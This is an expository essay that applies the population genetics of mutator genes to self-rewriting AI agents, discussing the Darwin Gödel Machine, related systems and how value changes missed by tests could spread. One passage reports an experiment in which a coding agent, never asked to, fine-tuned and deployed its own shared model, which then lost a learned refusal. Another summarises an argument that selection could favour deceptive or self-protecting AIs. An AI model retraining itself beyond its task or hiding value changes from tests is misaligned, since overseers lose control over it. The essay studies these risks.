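The mutation rate is stable when *DT* = 1. Selection favours some mutators when *DT* is below 1 and some antimutators when it is above 1. The stable rate depends mainly on *s*, because large improvements spread quickly and leave little time for the load to act. Population size and the supply of helpful mutations have much weaker effects. The stable rate may differ from the rate at which the population adapts fastest.

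Selection can also overshoot the stable rate. Suppose *DT* starts at 0.01 and a mutator raises the rate 300-fold. The new rate is three times the stable rate, but selection still favours the mutator because its larger supply of improvements outweighs its load in each round. Once the mutator has taken over, selection favours antimutators. This kind of overshoot does not happen when improvements spread one at a time.

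Overshooting could help to explain why the mutation rate in the LTEE population Ara−1 fell by half after its rise. The usual explanation is a shortage of large improvements. *Fixation probability of a nonmutator in a large population of asexual mutators* (2017) supports this by linking falling mutation rates to slowing adaptation, and cites several other experiments in which antimutators rose in well-adapted populations. In Ara−1, however, the typical benefit of a helpful mutation seems to have shrunk by no more than about 20% between the rise and the fall. By the formula above, that looks too little to halve the stable rate. Overshooting may not explain the fall either, since selection for the lower rate may have been too weak to act so quickly.

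### Why are mutation rates usually low?

Most organisms are already well adapted to their conditions, so few mutations help them. The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed the drift-barrier hypothesis, which leaves out helpful mutations and holds that selection lowers the mutation rate until the benefit of any further reduction is too small for selection to overcome genetic drift.

In an asexual population, a gene that halves the harmful mutation rate, *D*, has a selective advantage of about *D*/2 per generation, so the advantage shrinks as *D* falls. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes the end point, called the drift barrier, where the chance that such an antimutator gene takes over a population of size *N* has fallen to 1/*N*, the same as for a neutral gene.

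Recombination spares a mutator most of the fitness loss from the harmful mutations it causes, so selection can't lower the mutation rate as far in a sexual species as in an asexual one with the same population size. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* estimates the remaining fitness loss at about one generation's worth of harmful mutations.

The drift-barrier hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic drift. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates vary a thousandfold across living things and tend to be lower where effective populations are larger. It describes the drift barrier as the best explanation so far.

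The drift barrier concerns small changes in mutation rate, which selection can act on only in a large population. Raynes and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found selection against mutators in small populations. But their yeast mutators raised the mutation rate about twentyfold, which is enough for selection to act on even in a small culture. They also include helpful mutations, which the drift-barrier account treats as negligible.

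Yeast provides evidence against the drift-barrier hypothesis. If its mutation rate were already at the barrier, random mutations should nearly always raise it. Liu and Zhang found that the rate had clearly changed in 32 of the yeast lines they tested. It had fallen in 13 of those lines, and by at least half in ten of the 13. They also found that deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, cut the normal yeast mutation rate nearly in half. Mutations can therefore easily lower the rate, but yeast has not evolved a lower one.

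Liu and Zhang estimated the barrier for nine species. Yeast has about 0.0017 new mutations per generation in the parts of its genome that affect fitness, more than 3,000 times its estimated barrier. *E. coli* is about 2,000 times above its barrier, and humans are about 20 times above theirs. Mutation rates in seven natural yeast strains also differed far less than they would have without selection. Separate calculations indicated that selection had opposed both increases and decreases in the mutation rate.

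Something must therefore keep the mutation rate up. Helpful mutations could do this through hitchhiking, in which mutator genes spread along with the helpful mutations they produce. Accurate copying also takes time and energy, which would give less accurate cells a direct advantage. The yeast comparisons show that selection holds the rate at an intermediate level, but by themselves they do not distinguish between these two causes.

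In animals, the evidence for the drift barrier is mixed. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that animals pass on between about one new mutation per billion DNA letters and one per 100 million each generation, although generation times differ a thousandfold. Long-lived animals tend to have small effective populations, so the simple drift-barrier hypothesis predicts clearly higher rates for them. A recent extension of the hypothesis assumes that some mutators add a fixed number of mutations per year. Such a mutator would do more damage per generation in a long-lived species, which could cancel much of the effect of stronger drift. de Manuel and colleagues consider this plausible but doubt that population size alone explains the differences among mammals.

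### A worked example with AI agents

A small example shows how these forces might act on agents that rewrite themselves. All the numbers in it are invented.

In a hypothetical population, 100 "ready" agents rewrite themselves every generation and 100 "careful" agents do so every tenth generation. Each rewrite has a 2% chance of breaking the agent, in which case developers don't copy it, and a 0.5% chance of a capability gain that leads developers to make 10% more copies of it. Copies inherit both the agent's rewriting frequency and any capability gain. Developers keep the total at 200.

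The ready agents find 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 gains per generation, or one every two generations. The careful agents find 0.05 per generation, or one every twenty. The table shows the average number of working copies an agent leaves each generation, before developers trim the total back to 200.

| | Without the gain | With the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | 0.98 | 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078 |
| Careful | 0.998 | 0.998 × 1.10 = 1.098 |

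Before any agent finds a gain, the careful agents grow about 1.8% faster per generation because they break less often. Once a ready agent has a gain, its lineage grows about 8% faster than careful agents without one.

Most gains still disappear by chance. By the 2*s* rule, a gain survives about 18% of the time in a ready agent and 22% of the time in a careful one, whose lineage has a lighter load. At these survival rates, the ready agents produce a surviving gain about every 11 generations and the careful ones about every 90, so the ready agents produce one first in roughly nine contests out of ten.

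Ready agents can lose their advantage even if they find a gain first. The descendants of a single ready agent with the gain need about 60 generations to match 100 careful agents in number. In that time, the careful agents would find about three gains of their own, although on average fewer than one would survive. If a careful lineage acquires the same gain, it grows at 1.098, against 1.078 for the ready lineage, so the careful agents again grow 1.8% faster. They would also catch up if they could copy the improvement from a ready agent, as recombination would allow.

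The ready agents do best when new gains keep appearing. They grow faster than the careful agents while they are one gain ahead, and more slowly while the two groups are level. Over a long contest, they outgrow the careful agents if they hold that lead for more than about a fifth of the time. If gains run out before the ready agents have eliminated their rivals, selection favours the careful agents.

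The outcome of selection also depends on population size. There are four harmful rewrites for every helpful one, so the formula of Raynes and colleagues puts the critical size at roughly 20 agents. A developer who chose among a dozen agents would tend to end up with ones that are careful about rewriting themselves, while a developer who chose among hundreds would tend to end up with ones that rewrite themselves readily.

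Now suppose that developers test every rewrite before release and keep the previous version if the rewrite has broken the agent. With a perfect test, both kinds of agent leave 1.00 copies without the gain and 1.10 with it. The ready agents still find gains ten times as often, and their advantage while they are ahead rises from 8% to 10%. The two groups now grow equally fast once the careful agents catch up.

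A good but imperfect test has almost the same effect. If it catches 95% of broken rewrites, the careful agents' advantage at equal capability falls from 1.8% to about 0.09% per generation. In a population of 200, chance would outweigh a difference that small, much as it does at the drift barrier. The agents would carry almost none of the mutation load that limits mutators in bacteria.

The test does not remove changes it cannot detect. Suppose that 1% of working rewrites also alter an agent's values without affecting its test results. After 50 generations, about 40% of the surviving ready lineages would carry at least one such change, compared with about 5% of the careful ones. Testing does not change these percentages, but it makes the ready agents more likely to take over, and so makes altered values more common in the whole population.

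This conclusion is an inference from the mathematics of mutators. It assumes that value changes arise at a steady rate, that they do not affect which agents developers copy, and that rewriting and testing use no resources. If frequent rewriting took a lot of computing time, selection would directly disfavor the ready agents, even if testing caught every broken rewrite.

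## Do AI agents inherit a tendency to rewrite themselves?

Hitchhiking among AI agents first requires that agents differ in how readily they rewrite themselves and that their copies inherit the difference. Computers copy files exactly, so if a tendency to self-modify is stored in some part of an agent, a copy of that part has it too. It is less clear that today's agents have such a tendency of their own, because other programs and people often decide when an agent rewrites itself.

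### Where the tendency could sit

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that determines what the agent does next. Changes to the scaffold are faster to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but less stable.

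A tendency to self-modify could sit in any of these parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part of the agent | How it could carry the tendency |
|---|---|
| Weights | A trained habit of retraining the model when something fails |
| Control code | A routine that starts a rewrite after every tenth task |
| Instructions | A standing order to improve the agent's own tools |
| Memory | A note that an earlier rewrite solved a problem |
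| Tools | A ready-made script that makes retraining cheap |

Where a habit is stored matters because selection can act only on differences between agents. If a hundred agents run on the same model, they share any habit in its weights, and choosing among them cannot make that habit more common. Their instructions and memories can differ, so selection could act on a habit stored there.

Developers can also move a scaffold from one model to another. This is a form of recombination, because the new agent combines a scaffold from one lineage with weights from another. The new agent inherits any rewriting habit and capability gains stored in the scaffold, but not those stored in the old model's weights.

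Some models can change their own weights as well. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights, raised its score by 6.6 points and kept improving over eight editing sessions. In one family of models, only the largest could do it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the self-rewriting system that most resembles an evolving population. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, most changes can't be proved helpful, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

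A run begins with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights never change. The system then produces 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel, by repeating these steps:

1. Archive. The system keeps every agent it has admitted so far, including the original.
2. Choice of parent. It draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
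3. Self-edit. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds that feature to its code. The edited version is the child.
4. Benchmark. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in the main experiment the best agents went on to a total of 200.
5. Admission. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. It does not have to outscore its parent. The system discards all other children.

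For an agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the odds of becoming a parent are proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

If neither has any children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is therefore about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, the two are almost equally likely to become parents.

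The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in existing Python software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run. Among other changes, the agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the edits, so that improved agents never edited themselves, the best SWE-bench score was 39%, a gain of 19 points compared with 30 for the full system. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the score reached only 23%.

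*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) also describes an agent that can edit its entire Python codebase. Zhang and colleagues imitated its approach by always choosing the best-scoring agent as the parent, and reached 39.7%.

The gains come from changes to the scaffold, so they can carry over to another model. Zhang and colleagues tested the best SWE-bench scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the run had used. The model solved 59.5% of the tasks with that scaffold, compared with 19.0% with the original. The best Polyglot scaffold beat the original by only about one percentage point on other models.

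### The loop decides how often agents rewrite themselves

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the program that keeps the archive and chooses the parents. An agent rewrites itself once each time that program selects it, and instructions to rewrite itself more or less often would not change how many turns it gets. Agents therefore cannot inherit a higher or lower frequency of rewriting.

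The size of each rewrite is less constrained. A child could inherit instructions or tools that lead it to make larger edits when it rewrites itself. In this system, rewrite size is the only part of the tendency to self-modify that could vary between lineages and spread by hitchhiking.

The system selects directly for agents' ability to rewrite themselves. Of the 80 agents produced in the SWE-bench run, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. This is like a microbiologist throwing away every colony that had lost the ability to mutate. The benchmark adds to this selection because an agent edits itself with the same coding skills it needs for the test. Zhang and colleagues designed the system on the assumption that progress on the benchmark would also make agents better at improving themselves.

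If agents get better at rewriting themselves during such a run, direct selection is enough to explain it. The evidence that they improve is mixed. When the original agent made all the edits, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, a lower share than in the full system, which suggests that the full system's improved agents were safer editors. But the share was the same when agents edited themselves without an archive, so inherited skill alone can't explain the full system's higher share.

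The archive also prevents the kind of takeover that mutators achieve. It never removes an admitted agent, so no variant can be present in every agent unless the first agent had it. This also lets a lineage survive a bad rewrite. Two of the steps leading to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score. In a bacterial culture, faster-growing rivals might have eliminated that lineage.

Fixation can happen afterwards, when people choose an agent to use. If a company deploys thousands of copies of the best agent and nothing else, all of them carry every change that its ancestors accumulated, whether or not the change helped.

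### Choosing parents by their descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that agents with high benchmark scores can be poor starting points for further improvement. Their system therefore chooses each parent by its descendants' test results. The Huxley in its name is the biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

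In a hypothetical example, agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its children average 30%, while agent B solves 40% and its children average 45%. If both have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses A nearly twice as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to favour B.

This rule lets a trait spread even if it does nothing for an agent's own score, provided that it leads to better descendants. A mutator allele can spread in the same way, but nobody chooses bacteria for how well their descendants are likely to do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to search for agents that improve well, so if a tendency toward bold rewriting spread in it, the designers' rule would be the cause. The agents would still not control how often they got a turn to rewrite themselves.

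### Letting agents edit the improvement procedure

*Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper by Jenny Zhang and others, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents also edit the procedure for making modifications (Yu, Gong and colleagues, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). An agent's descendants can then inherit a new way of rewriting as well as the results of earlier rewrites. In *Hyperagents*, the agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, which also helped them improve at other kinds of task.

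An agent that can change how it rewrites itself comes closer to a mutator, because such a change can affect all the later changes in its lineage. The match would be closer still if agents could also set how often they rewrote themselves, as some evolving programs can set their own mutation rate.

Hitchhiking needs a population, and an editable procedure does not create one by itself. Yu and colleagues built a system with a "task agent", which edits software for solving optimization problems, and a "hyper agent", which edits the task agent's instructions and its own. The two agents take turns in a set order for 100 rounds, so here too the outer program determines how often self-editing happens.

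After each round, the system tests the new optimization software and stores it in a branching history, from which it picks a starting point for the next round. In the published procedure, only the software branches. A single pair of agents continues from round to round and keeps its latest instructions, even if the pair produced worse software. The agents inherit their own changes, but there is no selection between agents because the pair has no rivals.

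### An agent that retrained itself without being told to

In all the systems described so far, agents are told to improve themselves. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from the AI security company Irregular, examines whether an agent will do so without being asked. Irregular used one model to power both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The model was open-weights, meaning that its operator had the files containing its weights and could change them.

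The application translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular invented for the experiment. At first it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the weights and training tools, and could deploy a new version.

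The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples of the desired behaviour) and deployed the new version. From then on, the retrained model ran both the application and any new instance of the coding agent.

Irregular found that several factors affected how likely this was:

- Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and weights.
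- They proposed it less often when there was a clear way to fix the application itself.
- Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, although they did not complete the whole update as reliably.

These results show that agents can be ready to modify themselves even when no outer loop requires it, and they show one way later agents could inherit that readiness. Every later instance received the retrained weights, including anything else the training had changed. In one demonstration, the model lost a refusal it had learned. In another, the retrained model could repeat sensitive information without access to the original source.

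They do not show that the readiness to retrain was passed on. An experimenter could test this by giving the original and retrained models the same new maintenance task and tools, then comparing how often each chose to retrain. If the retrained model did so more often, and its own successors did too, that would be evidence of an inherited difference. Without such a comparison, inheritance of the tendency is inferred from the fact that new instances load the same weights.

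Much of what Irregular measured was the effect of the agents' surroundings. If every agent retrains when it finds training tools and none retrains without them, the agents have no difference in tendency that selection could favour. But surroundings can persist. An agent that left a working training script on the server would make retraining easier for its successors, even if their weights made them no more inclined to retrain.

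The effect of capability suggests a different explanation for any future spread of self-modification. If more capable models are more likely to retrain themselves, developers who choose the most capable model will also get more self-modification. This could happen even if human engineers had produced all of that model's capability. In hitchhiking, by contrast, rewriting spreads because it produced the gain that developers selected. Finding only that capable agents rewrite themselves more often would not distinguish between these explanations.

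The change also spread differently in Irregular's system than it would in a bacterial culture. Every service that used the shared weights got the new model at once. Agents that share a model have only one lineage of weights, however many are running, so a single agent's decision can have the effect of fixation without selection.

### Who does the selecting?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development already meets the conditions for evolution by natural selection, because AI systems vary, new ones keep features of earlier ones, and some spread more widely than others. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to AI and relax their controls. Systems that deceive people or protect themselves could then spread at the expense of more cooperative ones.

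The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that these minimal conditions do not determine which traits will spread. They compare AI development with domestication. Wolves that avoided or attacked people may have done well in the wild, but people bred dogs for obedience and tameness. Developers likewise choose among AI systems with purposes in mind, so even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

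Domestication weakens the argument for selfishness more than the argument for hitchhiking. A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk also spreads the other gene variants those cows carry, including some the farmer would reject if they were visible. Similarly, a developer who copies the agent with the best test score also copies its rewriting habits and any value changes the tests miss.

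Unlike a bacterial population, developers can decide how often agents rewrite themselves, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They can also look for an unwanted tendency and reject agents that have it. How much they use these options depends on how closely people supervise the changes.

At the leading laboratories, AI writes much of the code but people still direct most of the work. According to *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (Walsh, 2026), AI has reportedly written 80% of the codebase of Claude, Anthropic's model. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code. But about 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and AI had not significantly sped up the laboratory's progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*.

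A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help researchers design models, adjust settings, produce training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself, and said humans would continue to oversee it.

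The two accounts differ on how much AI speeds up the work, but in both, people are in charge of it. Independent evidence also suggests that the work still needs people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

The share of code that people steer is a better guide to who selects among new variants than the share that AI writes, which mainly shows where the variants come from. At Google DeepMind, the share that people steer is 88%, which puts the company much nearer to domestication than to wild evolution. Neither figure measures self-rewriting, because a laboratory's code includes much more than the agents that edit it. People can also steer a change without checking whether it makes a model more likely to modify itself.

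The number of competing lineages also matters. A laboratory choosing between a handful of candidate models resembles the developer with a dozen agents in the invented example, where selection favoured careful agents. Outside the laboratories, thousands of users could run agents on the same model, each with its own instructions and memory, and copy the setups that work best. If hitchhiking happens among today's agents, it is more likely there, with the scaffold carrying the tendency. In Irregular's experiment, the agent both made the new model and deployed it, so nobody had to select it.

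## Do agents' rewrites behave like mutations?

Frequent self-modification can hitchhike on capability gains only if agents that rewrite themselves more often also find more of those gains. Bacterial mutations arise regardless of what the cell needs, so more mutations mean more helpful ones. But an agent can read a record of its own failures before it edits its code. If it uses that record well, one careful rewrite could improve it more than ten careless ones, and selection would favour skill at rewriting over frequent rewriting.

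### A test borrowed from bacteriology

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked whether exposure to a virus causes bacteria to become resistant to it. They found that the resistance mutations arise independently of the virus. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He uses the public logs of six Darwin Gödel Machine runs to study a similar question about AI agents. The logs record each agent's parent, the failure that prompted the edit, and the result on every task.

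The system usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and shows it to a language model, which proposes a change to the agent's code. If the choice of task has no influence on the edit, the child should solve that task about as often as it solves the parent's other failed tasks. For example, if a parent fails 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them, the child would have a one-in-ten chance of solving the chosen task. Adding up these probabilities over all the edits gives the number of chosen tasks we would expect the children to solve by chance.

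The logs contained 145 edits suitable for this test. Of these, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, while undirected editing would have repaired about 16.4. Edits repaired 8.3% of the failures that prompted them and 11.6% of the parents' other failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the main run on SWE-bench, none of the 23 edits repaired its target. The test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 percentage points and a 72% chance of detecting one of 6 points, so it could have missed a small effect. Rong He also found no sign that edits helped more with tasks in the same programming language or software project as the failure that prompted them.

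The design of the system may explain part of this result. The system prompts the model to propose a general improvement instead of a fix for one problem, and the agent that writes the new code never sees the failure. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Such a change can be valuable and still look undirected, because it may help with all failures equally. In the logs, the choice of failure had no detectable influence on which failures a change repaired, but this is not evidence that the changes were poor.

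### Can selection turn undirected edits into progress?

A typical edit in the main run broke nearly as many tasks as it repaired (see the first section). Working edits raised the score by 1.1 points on average, but the effects of individual edits varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points after allowing for noise in the testing. Selection could therefore act on large differences, most of which passed from parent to child.

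Rong He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times to test whether selection alone could explain the rising scores. The simulated edits had true effects that averaged zero. The simulations used the spread of effects, the testing noise and the share of working agents measured in the same run, and the system's own rules for choosing parents.

| Version of the system | Average change per working edit | Best score in the real run | Median best score in simulations (middle 90%) |
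|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.1 points | 50% | 51% (37–65%) |
| Original agent makes all edits | −0.7 points | 39% | 44% (31–59%) |
| No archive | +0.1 points | 23% | 24% (23–27%) |

The version without an archive always edits the latest working agent, so a high score gives an agent no advantage. Scores started at 20% and never passed 23.3% in 80 attempts. If edits had raised the score by more than about half a percentage point on average, it would probably have gone higher.

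Rong He calls the simulation a sufficiency check. It shows that undirected edits and selection would be enough to produce scores like these, but not that they did. The simulations' settings came from the runs they were meant to reproduce, so the close match is not an independent prediction. The match in the last row is especially weak evidence because the simulation of that run treats all the variation between parent and child as testing noise, so the simulated score could hardly rise.

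Edits with a modest average benefit could also explain the main run. It had only 39 working edits, and their measured effects had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The average gain of 1.1 points is therefore uncertain by about 2.3 points in either direction, so the true average could be zero or three points per edit.

For the comparison with mutators, the supply of helpful edits matters more than their average effect. As a rough estimate, 57% of working edits would help if their effects followed a bell curve with the measured average and spread. Roughly half of all attempts produced no working agent, so about 28% of attempts would help and 72% would fail or do harm. That is fewer than three bad rewrites for every good one, compared with four in the invented example and 100 harmful mutations per helpful one in the microbial calculations of Raynes and colleagues.

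Agents that rewrote themselves more often should find more gains, because so many of the edits were helpful. This is an inference, since none of these runs varied how often agents rewrote themselves.

### Safer edits or more edits?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the full system's lead to self-improvement that builds on itself, with better coding agents making better edits. Rong He found no evidence of this in the scores, since edits by stronger agents did not produce larger gains. But by his count, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did the editing. The gap was much wider on Polyglot, at 75% and 23%.

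The published percentages imply that both SWE-bench runs produced about 17 working agents in their first 40 attempts. In the next 40, the self-editing run produced about 22, and the run in which the original agent did the editing produced about 9. The rise from 17 to 22 is small enough to be chance. The fall from 17 to 9 is larger, and its timing suggests that the original agent did worse as it edited descendants that differed more and more from itself.

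Rong He likens the higher success rate to mutational robustness, in which a population evolves genotypes that mutations damage less. An agent whose edits seldom break its code leaves more working descendants from the same number of attempts. Selection could therefore favour safer rewriting without favouring more frequent rewriting. A typical bacterial mutator cannot become safer in this way, because its broken repair gene raises the rates of helpful and harmful mutations together.

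Safer editing has a limited benefit. In the first half of the SWE-bench run, 43% of rewrites produced a working agent, so even perfect editing would multiply the number of working agents by only about 2.3. A lineage whose rewrites nearly all work could produce more working variants only by rewriting itself more often. Success here means only that the new agent works, so a rewrite can count as safe while changing the agent's behaviour in ways the test does not measure.

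### When agents aim their edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine runs, language models from 2024 were asked for general improvements. Rong He also tested editing under conditions that made the edits easier to target. He gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a question it had failed, its own response and the correct answer. The model then rewrote its instructions for answering questions.

This time the edits were directed. They repaired the question shown in 52% of cases, compared with 27% for the model's other failures. Yet the model's overall score fell. The average edit repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers out of 180 questions, for a net change of

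(10 − 44) / 180 ≈ −19 percentage points.

Much of the damage came from edits to a line that set the length and format of answers. More lenient scoring recovered about half of the loss. Edits did better when the starting instructions contained planted mistakes, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Many failures then shared a cause, and the average edit fixed about 21 failures and broke about 11 correct answers.

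A second experiment, planned in advance, kept the target question the same and varied the feedback. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often when it saw its failure on that question than when it saw another failure of the same kind. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance. An agent that answered questions by writing short programs showed no difference. Its failures of the same kind tended to share a cause, so any of them was equally useful as feedback.

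Better-aimed edits did not reliably raise scores on held-out questions. After eight rounds of editing and selection, Qwen3-4B gained about 14 points on these questions if its instructions had contained the planted rounding rule, and almost nothing otherwise. The gain seems to depend on whether many failures share a cause that an edit can fix, although the experiments did not isolate this factor.

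Feedback can also help for reasons that have little to do with its content. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts for three sets of problems using feedback based on deliberately wrong answers. The resulting prompts did not perform significantly worse than those based on correct answers, probably because most improvements were general advice, such as reasoning step by step or answering concisely. Still, prompts revised with feedback often did better than prompts revised without any examples.

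A stronger model appears to target its edits better. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 revised a coding agent's scaffold for ten rounds. Before each test, it predicted which tasks its changes would fix and which they would break. About a third of the fixes it predicted occurred, and it predicted about half of all the fixes that occurred. Both figures are roughly five times what random guessing would achieve. The coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

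GPT-5.4 was much worse at predicting damage, foreseeing only about 11% of the tasks that its changes broke, roughly twice the rate of random guessing. An editor like this is directed towards gains but has little control over what else it changes, so unforeseen side effects could accompany a gain much as passenger mutations accompany a helpful one. Lin and colleagues measured broken tasks, so extending this to changes in values is an inference. Their figures may also overstate how well the model targets improvements, because it is easy to predict that a change will fix a task the agent already solves in some attempts.

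*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found less benefit in another test on Terminal-Bench. The edits looked sensible, but most recorded fixes for particular failures, which a competent agent could often have rediscovered during the task. The edits saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but rarely turned failures into successes.

### The same edits again and again

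Even an edit that ignores the failure shown is not random, because language models make some kinds of change more often than others. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this bias by removing selection. They had language models mutate small programs that steered an agent around a grid, 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid change. They counted how many different structural forms appeared in each chain of mutations, ignoring details such as whether an instruction referred to left or right.

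In a typical chain, the language model visited about 10 forms. Classical random mutation, which replaces part of a program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 from the same starting programs. The language model visited fewer than 20 forms in 87% of its chains, and some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Because no selection favoured particular programs, this convergence must come from how the language model changes them.

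The strength of the bias depended on the model and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as one form in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225. Another model visited about 140 forms, nearly as many as random mutation did, when a prompt asked for exploratory changes. The experiment used one simple language and did not measure what the programs did. Two programs with the same structure can behave differently, so programs that converged in form may not have converged in behaviour.

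Similar repetition occurs under selection. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of systems in which language models evolve programs for mathematics and programming problems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's overall design were more likely to improve its score.

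Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The models almost never produced the same program again, but the typical rerun reached 76% of the original score, so much of a gain can be recovered from the same starting point.

These systems evolve separate programs instead of rewriting themselves. If self-rewriting agents behave the same way, frequent rewriting would have less of an advantage, for two reasons. First, some of the extra rewrites would repeat earlier changes, so ten times as many rewrites would find fewer than ten times as many gains. Second, rivals that rewrite less often could find similar gains later. In the invented example, careful agents had the advantage whenever they caught up.

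Bacterial mutators with different broken repair genes also produce biased mutations, so bias alone does not distinguish agents from microbes. Which mutator does better depends on the antibiotic. Similarly, which language model works better for a lineage of agents could depend on the task.

### Skill against frequency

The mathematical model of Lo and Zhao covers the opposite extreme from blind mutation, because it assumes that every rewrite moves an agent in the right direction. In each generation, the agent generates *n* variants of itself, keeps the best one and improves it further by learning. Over the long run, its remaining loss shrinks at the rate

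−2 ln(1 − λ) + 2*G*.

λ is the share of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation, and *G* is the average contribution from the best of the *n* variants. In the numerical example, λ is 0.1 and a single variant can close at most half of the gap. An agent that tries one variant per generation needs about 6.2 generations to remove 99% of its initial loss. With ten variants per generation it needs 3.9, so ten times as much rewriting less than doubles the speed.

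In this example, even an unlimited number of variants would raise the long-run rate by a factor of only about 1.9, since *G* cannot exceed ln 2. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the rate by a factor of 2.4 with one variant per generation. Lo and Zhao also prove that when producing variants uses resources, the number of variants that minimizes resource use stays the same or falls as learning improves. If developers selected agents for low resource use, the agents that learn best might be those that try the fewest variants.

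Skill at rewriting can also pass from one agent to its descendants. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents reworked their own improvement procedure while working on other kinds of task. They were then better at producing agents that graded solutions to mathematics problems, although they had not worked on that task before. Agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine showed almost no gain of this kind.

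An inherited skill at rewriting could spread by hitchhiking with the gains it helps an agent's descendants find, even if it does nothing for the agent's own score. Better rewriting could then spread without agents rewriting themselves more often. A lineage that needed fewer rewrites to reach each gain would probably also pick up fewer passenger changes, unless its rewrites were larger or had more side effects.

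## Do rewrites made for capability also change an agent's values?

Edits that make an agent more capable often have side effects. For example, GPT-5.4's edits to a coding agent broke tasks that the model had not predicted would break. But a broken task is only a loss of skill. Hitchhiking can spread new values only if the same rewriting also changes what agents pursue or refuse to do.

### What can researchers measure?

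Researchers can't read an agent's values directly, so they study its behaviour. They give it harmful requests and count how often it refuses or complies. They also look for gaming, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task properly.

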